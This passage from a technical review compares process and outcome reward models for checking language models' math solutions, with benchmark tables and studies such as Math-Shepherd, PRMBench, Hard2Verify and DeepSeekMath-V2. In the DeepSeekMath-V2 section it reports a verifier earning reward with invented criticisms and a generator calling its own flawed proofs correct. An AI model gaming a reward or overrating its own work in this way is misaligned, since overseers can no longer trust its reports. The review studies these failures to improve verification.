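| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Majority voting scored 66.2% on the best-of-8 test, higher than any of the PRMs. The Qwen team's rollout labels and the language model's labels cover the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. PRM800K contains different solutions, so differences from its row may also come from the solutions.

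Rollout labels worked better than human labels on easy problems but much worse on hard ones. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, a verifier trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels had an F1 of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for one trained on human labels. On the Olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, the scores were 19.8 and 44.3, even though the human labels covered only MATH problems. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues blame the reliance on the completer, which can reach a right answer from a wrong step and a wrong answer from a correct one.

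Wang, Li and colleagues found that, on MATH, a PRM trained on their rollout labels beat one trained on PRM800K. But their test was best-of-N selection among solutions from open models, and they note that PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 and that their own dataset was four times as large. A PRM can therefore be better at picking answers and still be worse at finding errors.

Except for the Math-Shepherd data, the two tests in the table rank the labels in opposite orders. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues think best-of-N gives weak PRMs inflated scores because it checks only the final answer. Suppose a PRM has to choose between candidate E, which has a right answer but bad working, and a candidate with a wrong answer. Best-of-N rewards the PRM for picking E, so a PRM that correctly gives E a low score could lose a point.

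Many PRMs are lenient in this way. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the Math-Shepherd PRM found the error 13.9% of the time on average, and every other PRM that outside teams had released averaged under 30%. Four of them gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Whether step scores are combined by taking their minimum or their product, the result depends largely on the lowest one, so these PRMs were often scoring the answer, much as an ORM does.

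To reduce the noise, the Qwen team kept a solution only when the rollout labels and the language model's labels marked the same step as its first error. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the rest did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. The best-of-8 results hardly changed. *Athena* (2025) uses a similar filter without a judge, keeping only step labels that are the same for a weak and a strong completer.

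The Qwen team applied their filter to 3 million solutions, which left 1.5 million. Hard labels clearly beat soft ones after filtering, although the two had been about equal before. The best hard label was the most lenient, which marks a step correct if at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. The final 7-billion-parameter PRM had an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that had judged the steps scored 61.2. The PRM was therefore better at finding errors than the model that helped label its training data. Its best-of-8 accuracy was 67.6%, slightly above majority voting.

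### Too much credit for plausible steps

That 7-billion-parameter PRM still accepted most wrong steps in a different test, PRMBench. Language models inserted particular kinds of error into the test's solutions, and people then checked them. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that the PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps and 69.3% of the wrong ones.

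They attribute this partly to unbalanced training data. Even a wrong solution usually has several correct steps before its first error. In PRM800K, 14.2% of solutions end correctly but 73.1% of steps are correct, so a model could match 73.1% of the labels by accepting every step. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen PRM learned from different data. GenPRM, another model they list, doesn't share the bias. It accepted only about 26% of wrong steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

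Their training method, PRISM, compares two possible next steps after the same opening. If r⁺ is the score of the correct step and r⁻ the score of the wrong one, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the scores grows. Suppose a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong one that shares most of its reasoning scores 0.80. Cross-entropy would push the 0.80 hard towards 0, and might drag down the sound reasoning that the two steps share. The paired loss only widens the gap, which is enough for ranking candidates.

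PRM800K provided about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took later steps from a solution and used them as wrong next steps. After "a batch is 24 cookies", for example, "96 ÷ 16 = 6" is true but comes too early, because nothing has yet shown that there are 96 cookies. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs with no new human labels. They trained the model on easy pairs before harder ones and left out pairs that it ranked in the wrong order.

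PRISM cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Ordinary training with added data lowered the share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%, so the paired loss mattered. Agrawal and colleagues also report better accuracy when PRISM selects solutions or guides a search.

On ProcessBench, however, the F1 score hardly changed. On the OlympiadBench problems, PRISM found 58.5% of first errors, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of sound solutions, down from 85.5%, and F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. Some of the improvement on PRMBench may therefore come from generally stricter scoring. Teaching a PRM to reject true statements that come too early could also make it reject legitimate shortcuts.

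### Training pairs with a known first error

Another way to avoid noisy labels is to insert the errors deliberately. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has checked. Their program changes one step, for instance by using "if A then B" as if it were "if B then A". For most types of error, the prover confirms that the new conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. The program then works out the rest of the chain as if the false conclusion were true. They translate both the original and the altered chain into English.

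One example is about a baker called Monkey Buns. The correct chain takes seven steps to conclude that he never took over the family bakery. The flawed chain leaves out the step showing that he makes animal-shaped pastries, but still uses that fact to reach the same conclusion. Checking only the final answer would pass the flawed chain, but the chain's training label marks the step where the reasoning fails.

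Chi and Wang trained PRMs on 20,000 of these examples and used them to choose among eight candidates on seven tests of logical reasoning. With a Qwen model, the average score was 0.615, compared with 0.567 when the untrained model chose, 0.540 for majority voting and 0.800 for a perfect selector. With a Llama model, training raised the average from 0.528 to 0.591. Whether the trained Llama PRM beat majority voting is unclear, because the paper reports an average of 0.574 for voting, but the seven voting scores it lists average 0.609.

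Finding the first error was harder than judging individual steps. Gemini 3.1, the best of five general-purpose models that Chi and Wang tested on their own examples, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of solutions.

The training carried over only weakly to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's F1 rose from 4.1 to 19.2. The Qwen team reached a far higher 56.5 by training a different base model on human labels. Chi and Wang note that their templates may not cover the mistakes language models make in open-ended reasoning.

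## Outcome and process scoring compared

Step labels take more work to produce than answer checks, so a PRM is worth training only if it selects better solutions than an ORM. Researchers have compared the two several times by using each to select from the same candidates. PRMs did better in competition mathematics, but not in a later test that covered many subjects.

### A near tie on school arithmetic

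*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, by Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), was the first thorough comparison of the two methods. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter generator on the worked solutions in GSM8K and drew 96 candidates for each test problem. They trained their ORM on 96 solutions, checked by final answer, for each of about 7,100 training problems. Their PRM started as a copy of the ORM and then trained on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake.

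Each verifier chose by a weighted vote. The system added up the scores of all candidates with the same final answer, then returned the best-scoring candidate from the group with the highest total. People then read 200 of the solutions with right answers from each method and looked for wrong steps.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
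| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both verifiers cut faulty reasoning by more than half, but the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. The readers often disagreed, and the error rates depend on how their objections are counted. If a step is wrong only when both readers objected, the rates are 0.6% for the ORM and 0.5% for the PRM. If any objection counts, they are 8.3% and 6.5%.

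The generator's training made a bigger difference to the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained another generator on its own solutions, keeping only those with right answers. When an ORM chose among this generator's solutions, 16.6% of the chosen answers were wrong, not much worse than before, but 12.4% of the right answers had faulty reasoning. One solution contains the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reaches the correct total of 12.

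The ORM had also learned to judge steps to some extent. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer-based labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

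### A clear lead for PRMs on MATH

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on harder problems and with far more step labels. Both verifiers were built on GPT-4 and ranked up to 1,860 candidates for each of 500 MATH problems. The PRM's top choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, while the ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of ways to improve models after their main training, estimates the gain from process supervision at about 8%.

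The PRM's lead grew with the number of candidates and appeared at every level of difficulty. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM, unlike the PRM, became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates rose, because larger samples contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

However, the two verifiers were trained on different solutions. The PRM was trained on PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing solutions with wrong answers. The ORM was trained on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that did not overlap with PRM800K. The PRM's lead could therefore be partly due to better-chosen examples. The ORM's training labels were also based on the answer key, so solutions that reached the right answer by luck, such as candidate E, were labeled correct.

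To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues trained much smaller verifiers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. The large PRM stood in for human labelers. They tried three kinds of label:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first error
- one label per solution, marked correct only if the large PRM accepted every step
- one label per solution from the answer key

With 500 candidates per problem, the verifier trained on step labels was the most accurate at every training set size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM worked better than labels from the answer key. Correct answers reached through wrong reasoning therefore explain part of the ORM's weakness, and the rest comes from labels that don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. This experiment is fairer than the large one, but it relies on a learned verifier to label each step.

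It also offers a way to reconcile the two studies. In the small experiment, a few solutions with step labels were about as useful as many with outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues had made roughly this comparison, between 1,560 solutions with step labels and hundreds of thousands of answer checks.

Lightman and colleagues also tested the large verifiers on recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. These were AP exams, which are university-level tests for American high-school students, and the AMC, a mathematics competition. Each method chose among 100 candidates.

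| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The ORM scored below majority voting on all three AP exams, and its small overall lead over voting came only from the AMC. The PRM scored highest on every test, although it beat voting by only two questions in physics. Chemistry and physics were new subjects for a PRM trained on MATH, but their questions still called for short calculations.

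### Fourteen subjects and a different winner

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the PRM's advantage extends beyond mathematics. It compared discriminative and generative versions of each verifier. A discriminative verifier outputs a score directly, as all the verifiers above do, while a generative verifier writes a critique of the solution before giving its verdict.

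On GSM8K and MATH, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as expected. Generative verifiers did better than discriminative ones, and the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM.

They then trained all four on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects from law to engineering. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had labeled the steps of the training solutions. The table shows how accurately each verifier, built on a 14-billion-parameter model, chose among 16 candidates.

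| Generator | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |

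The generative ORM scored highest with every generator, but it took about 0.057 seconds per candidate, over 100 times as long as a discriminative verifier. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM "not competitive", which is fair when there are few candidates. With 16 candidates, it averages 65.5%, level with both discriminative verifiers, and it beats them on solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama model. Scoring steps therefore gave no advantage on these questions, but it did much worse only when compared with the generative ORM.

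The test may also favour ORMs, because it checks only the final answer, which a generator can easily guess. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so on these a generator guessing at random would have an 81% chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts. The results therefore don't show which verifier finds more solutions with sound reasoning.

### Do noisy labels explain it?

Lee and colleagues give noisy step labels as one of two explanations for the PRMs' results. When they randomly flipped some of PRM800K's human labels, the discriminative PRM got much worse.

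Relabeling the steps helped only a little. The team had Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the MMLU-Pro steps, which replaced about 60% of the labels. On the smaller Llama model's solutions, the discriminative PRM's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, compared with 65.4% for the discriminative ORM and 70.0% for the generative ORM. Gemini's labels may have been noisy too.

The generative PRM performed well despite flipped labels in mathematics, so Lee and colleagues blame its training data instead. They kept a training critique only if its verdicts on the steps matched the labels up to the first error. This rule discarded 72% of the critiques, especially those of long solutions, so the PRM was trained on few long solutions. But a looser rule that kept 45.5% of the critiques instead of 28% raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 64.8%.

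### How errors add up over long solutions

The other explanation is length. A PRM judges every step, so a long solution gives it more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly rejects each correct step with probability e, independently of the other steps. A sound solution with T steps passes only if the PRM accepts all of them, which has probability

(1 − e)ᵀ

Realistic values of e come from PRMBench, where Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, measured how often verifiers accept correct and wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B, an open PRM, rejected 4.5% of correct steps, and Gemini 2.0 Thinking, a general-purpose model, rejected 11%. If these rates stayed the same at every length, sound solutions would pass this often:

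| Correct steps rejected | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 4.5% (ReasonEval-7B) | 79% | 63% | 40% | 16% |
| 11% (Gemini 2.0 Thinking) | 56% | 31% | 10% | 1% |

If the verifier has to accept or reject each solution, even a small error rate per step becomes a serious problem by 40 steps. Best-of-N only has to rank solutions, so the effect depends on whether their lengths differ. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps and 78.8% of wrong ones. A ten-step solution with one wrong step therefore passes with probability 0.955⁹ × 0.788, or 52%, against 63% for a sound one. The sound solution is about 1.2 times as likely to pass, and that ratio is the same whenever the two solutions are equally long. But a five-step solution with one wrong step passes 66% of the time, more often than the sound ten-step solution.

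Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for PRMs that multiply their step scores. Let Δ be the difference between the logarithm of the PRM's score and that of the true probability that the solution is correct. Then the average of Δ² is at least

(σ² − 2kρ)T

Here σ² is the average variance of the error at each step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that partly cancel when they are within k steps of each other. As long as σ² is larger than 2kρ, the lower limit rises in proportion to T. The researchers also derive an upper limit for ORMs that doesn't depend on T, but they assume that the variance of an ORM's error stays bounded however long the solution is. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that errors accumulate in PRMs, but the claim that they don't accumulate in ORMs rests on experiments.

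In those experiments, PRMs did lose more accuracy than ORMs as solutions got longer. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average number of steps with each verifier's gain over majority voting across the 14 subjects. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, practically zero (−0.06) for the discriminative PRM, and positive for both ORMs.

The method of combining step scores mattered less than this explanation suggests. Averaged over the five generators, the discriminative PRM reached 65.4% accuracy with the minimum step score, 65.2% with the product and 64.5% with the last step's score alone. Using only the last score avoids multiplying errors together but was slightly less accurate, so accumulated errors can't be the whole reason that the PRM failed to beat the ORM.

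Lee and colleagues also point to solutions that recover from a mistake. Many PRMs learn to treat everything after the first error as wrong, so they may reject these solutions. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions had a wrong step and a right answer, and PRMs were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right. But this group includes lucky solutions like candidate E as well as genuine recoveries, so some of the rejections may have been justified.

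When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance dropped sharply, so the ORMs were not simply recognising right answers. This fits Uesato and colleagues' finding that an ORM can learn something about steps from answer checks alone.

### The step errors that PRMs miss

PRMBench also shows which kinds of mistake a PRM misses. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert the errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. People checked a tenth of the examples and judged over 92% of the changes to be correct.

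The benchmark's score is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct steps. Random guessing scores 50. The table compares 14 open process reward models (PRMs) with people.

| Kind of error | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen PRM, 72B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing conditions | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
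| Rules that don't apply to the problem | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statements | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| False statements | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
| False statements made with confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

PRMs did best when a step was false in itself and worst when each statement could be true but the statements didn't fit together properly. Whether redundant steps count as errors is debatable, because they don't make a solution wrong. Missing conditions are more serious, because a solution that divides by x without ruling out x = 0 can still reach the right answer.

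One problem in PRMBench is to find a product of four terms containing cosines. In steps 8 to 13, the altered solution wrongly uses a formula for adding sines. The Math-Shepherd PRM scored those steps between 0.72 and 0.79, barely lower than the correct steps before them, which it scored between 0.77 and 0.88.

The models in this test date from early 2025 or before. The best general-purpose models scored 68.8 overall, just above the Qwen PRM's 68.2, while people scored 83.8. More recently, Agrawal and colleagues used their paired training method to raise a smaller Qwen PRM from 65.5 to 67.3. Its score on circular reasoning rose the most, from 55.0 to 63.2.

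Some PRMs instead reject too many correct steps. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), a similar test for medical reasoning, one released medical PRM caught 83.8% of wrong steps but rejected so many correct ones that its overall score was only 56.1.

A good score on PRMBench is weak evidence that a PRM selects answers well. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight candidates on MATH and OlympiadBench. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score, 47.0, but the second-highest selection accuracy, 74.3%. The Qwen PRM with the highest PRMBench score had a selection accuracy of 73.4%. However, all seven selection accuracies were within 2.4 points of each other, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest relationship.

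### Learning about steps without step labels

Step labels may be less necessary if an ORM can learn to judge steps from final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a verifier built on a distilled DeepSeek model got better at finding wrong steps even though its training rewarded only correct verdicts on final answers. The same training quickly made a verifier built on a Qwen model better at judging final answers, but that verifier later got worse at finding wrong steps. The DeepSeek model was already better at checking solutions step by step, so outcome training may strengthen that ability more easily than it creates it.

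A theoretical result about training generators points in the same direction. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the training algorithms. But a polynomial factor can be large, so learning from outcomes could still require much more data.

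In practice, checking the steps can still help. In *PRIME* (2026), a generator earned a reward during training only if a verifier approved both its reasoning and its answer. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 41.7% accuracy, compared with 37.1% when the reward depended on the answer alone.

Scoring steps is also useful before a solution is finished, when there is no final answer to judge. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a general verifier chose each of an AI agent's actions from several proposals. On TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, the success rate rose from 48.7% with one proposal per step to 55.7% with nine.

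The table lists the main differences between the two kinds of verifier and the evidence for each.

| Verifier | Property | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORM | Needs | Many sampled solutions and an answer key | Uesato and colleagues trained one with no step labels |
| ORM | Detects | Solutions with wrong answers, and some wrong steps | Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time in Uesato and colleagues |
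| ORM | Fails | When training solutions reach right answers by luck | Labels that required sound steps worked better than the answer key in Lightman and colleagues |
| PRM | Needs | Accurate step labels | Flipping labels at random badly hurt a discriminative PRM in Lee and colleagues |
| PRM | Detects | Wrong steps, especially plainly false statements | The 72B Qwen PRM scored 73.7 on false statements in Song and colleagues |
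| PRM | Fails | On missing conditions and circular reasoning | 14 PRMs averaged 54.4 and 52.9 in Song and colleagues |
| PRM | Fails | On long solutions | PRMs lost more accuracy with length than ORMs in Lee and colleagues |

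## Models that judge solutions in words, including their own

A generative verifier can redo a calculation in its written critique before it gives a verdict, whereas a discriminative verifier outputs a score without writing out any work. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write out their checks before giving a verdict.

### From a critique to a score

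Their verifier scores a candidate as follows:

1. It reads the problem and the candidate.
2. It writes a critique that goes through the steps and points out any that are wrong.
3. It answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability it gives to the token "Yes".
4. Critiques are partly random, so the verifier writes K of them and the final score is the average.

score = (1/K) Σᵢ P("Yes" | problem, candidate, critique i)

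Using the probability instead of the bare verdict makes it possible to rank several candidates that all get a "Yes".

Suppose the verifier writes three critiques of candidate D, which divides 96 cookies by 12 instead of 16. (The figures are invented.) In one, it checks only the arithmetic, finds that 96 ÷ 12 is 8, and then scores D at 0.92. In the other two, it compares the 12 with the 16 people in the problem, and then scores D at 0.03 and 0.05. The average is 0.33, well below the 0.82 that put D first in the original example.

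Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues give a real example. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the task is to find the percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly totals the time at 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. A discriminative verifier scored it 0.84. A critique from the generative verifier corrected the 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, which makes 20%, and the verifier's average score over 32 critiques was 0.25.

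The verifier is trained with the ordinary language-model objective, predicting the next token, on example critiques and verdicts. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the critiques for GSM8K, and the researchers kept those with the right verdict. This filter is weak by itself because a guessed yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. The researchers therefore showed Gemini a reference solution with the correct answer while it wrote, which made the resulting verifiers much better. The verifier never saw a reference solution in training or in use.

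On GSM8K, selection with this verifier raised accuracy from 73% for a single attempt to 93.4%. Although it was trained only on grade-school problems, it also raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates, and it needed about a sixth as many candidates as a discriminative verifier to reach the same MATH accuracy. On college mathematics questions, its lead over the discriminative verifier was smaller, 56.1% to 53.0%. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without a critique did only as well as a discriminative verifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from writing critiques. This takes a lot of compute, because writing 32 critiques for each of 32 candidates means 1,024 critiques for one problem.

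In 2025 researchers began to train generative verifiers by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts and needs no example critiques. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes a verifier that compares solutions with a reference answer, and uses the verifier's confidence as a reward to train generators in many subjects. Other teams worked on verifying mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key.

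### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2 is a model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and also judges them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it. They first collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample on a three-level rubric:

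- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and then give a score. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the experts' score and s′ was the verifier's, provided it used the required format.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a proof 0 gets full reward even if every criticism it wrote is imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on critiques graded by mathematicians, to check whether the criticisms are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that correct scores with invented criticisms no longer earned full reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with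 no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, and the verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's grades.

The generator had a different fault. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (self-assessment score)

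The self-assessment score is 1 − |s′ − s| times the meta-verifier's grade, where s is now the verifier's score for the proof and s′ the generator's own. If the written self-assessment earns full marks from the meta-verifier, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
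| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Overrating a bad proof always costs something. The generator earns most by finding the flaws in its draft and fixing them before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labels. Shao and colleagues had the verifier write many critiques of each new proof and the meta-verifier check the ones that reported a flaw. A proof got the lowest score that enough confirmed critiques supported, or a 1 if none were confirmed. This procedure entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training, and they say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment.

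For the hardest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight critiques, and writes a revised proof from every pair. This continues for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem:

| Competition | Fully solved | Points |
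|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the Putnam score of 118 out of 120 beats the best human score of 90. Because people did the grading, these results are better evidence than the paper's tests that used the model's own verifier to measure proof quality. Each of the 20 fully solved problems had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually found real flaws in its own work. A model can therefore learn to judge its own proofs usefully, at least after training against a separate verifier and with thousands of critiques per problem.

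### Why a second look by the same model adds little

Without such training, a model that checks its own solution is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Candidates B and C in the cookie problem both overlook the "two" in "two dozen". A second reading will probably catch the mistake if the model skipped the word by chance, but if it takes "two dozen" to mean 12, it will accept 4 × 12 = 48 again. Errors are called correlated when the generator and the judge tend to make them on the same problems.

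Suppose a generator is wrong on a fraction p of problems, and a judge gives the wrong verdict on the same fraction. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and 1,000 solutions, 800 solutions are correct and 200 are wrong. The judge then accepts the following:

| Correlation | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share correct among accepted | Gain over no judge |
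|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 640 | 40 | 94.1% | 14.1 points |
| 0.5 | 720 | 120 | 85.7% | 5.7 points |
| 0.8 | 768 | 168 | 82.1% | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% | none |

The judge is right 80% of the time in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show how useful it is. A correlation of 0.5 removes more than half of the benefit, and 0.8 removes most of it.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the quantity in the last column, which they call verifier gain, for open models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, AIME and general knowledge questions. The 21 models trained to follow instructions each judged solutions of its own, from siblings (other models in the same family, such as a smaller Qwen3) and from unrelated families. None had been trained specifically as a verifier. Verifier gain was smallest when models judged themselves, somewhat larger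 for siblings and largest for unrelated models. It also shrank as the generator's and judge's solutions became more alike.

Better problem-solvers were not better at improving their own answers. The more accurate a model was as a solver, the more often it accepted wrong solutions from itself and related models, though it accepted slightly fewer from unrelated models. Shared misconceptions would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points from any judge, and its remaining mistakes may be hard for anyone to spot. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves less for a further check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

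*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how three leading models of 2025 judged proofs by themselves and each other, with mixed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It was also worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so these were probably just hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted nearly every step, regardless of which model had written it.

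Taking more verdicts from one judge doesn't correct a mistake that all its critiques share. When Pandit and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, judge proofs with little reasoning, a majority vote of up to 16 verdicts was hardly better than a single verdict. Letting the same model reason for longer in one attempt raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9. Combining different judges may not help either. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that averaging the scores of several models was generally no better for selecting proofs than using the best single judge.

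### How accurately models judge proofs

Hard2Verify tests verifiers on proofs that leading models wrote for recent competition problems. It has 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking their 1,860 steps. They marked strictly, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error or used a result without enough justification. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct.

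Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The scores below are F1 scores like ProcessBench's. Guessing at random on the first two tasks gives about 50, and accepting everything gives 0.

| Verifier | Judging each step | Judging whole solutions | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
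| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The Qwen PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama scored 58.0. The weaker verifiers failed on Hard2Verify because they marked almost every step as correct. In one solution, Gemini wrote that an equation holds in general but proved it for only one input, and a 36-billion-parameter open model accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

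The verifiers' scores also depended on how the task was worded. When they had to mark every step instead of just naming the first wrong one, GPT-5's score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models did worse.

Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps that each of the three leading models got right when solving a problem with the share it judged correctly afterwards. The share judged correctly was usually higher, which they take as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the solving score is easy to beat, because a judge that accepted every step would match it, and one that also caught a few errors would exceed it.

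A high score on a proof benchmark can also come from cues that have little to do with mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", and otherwise accepts it only if it contains a line of three hyphens. The rule was right on 65.1% of the proofs in a widely used collection, while GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the text reached 75.3%, compared with 70.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 90% for people.

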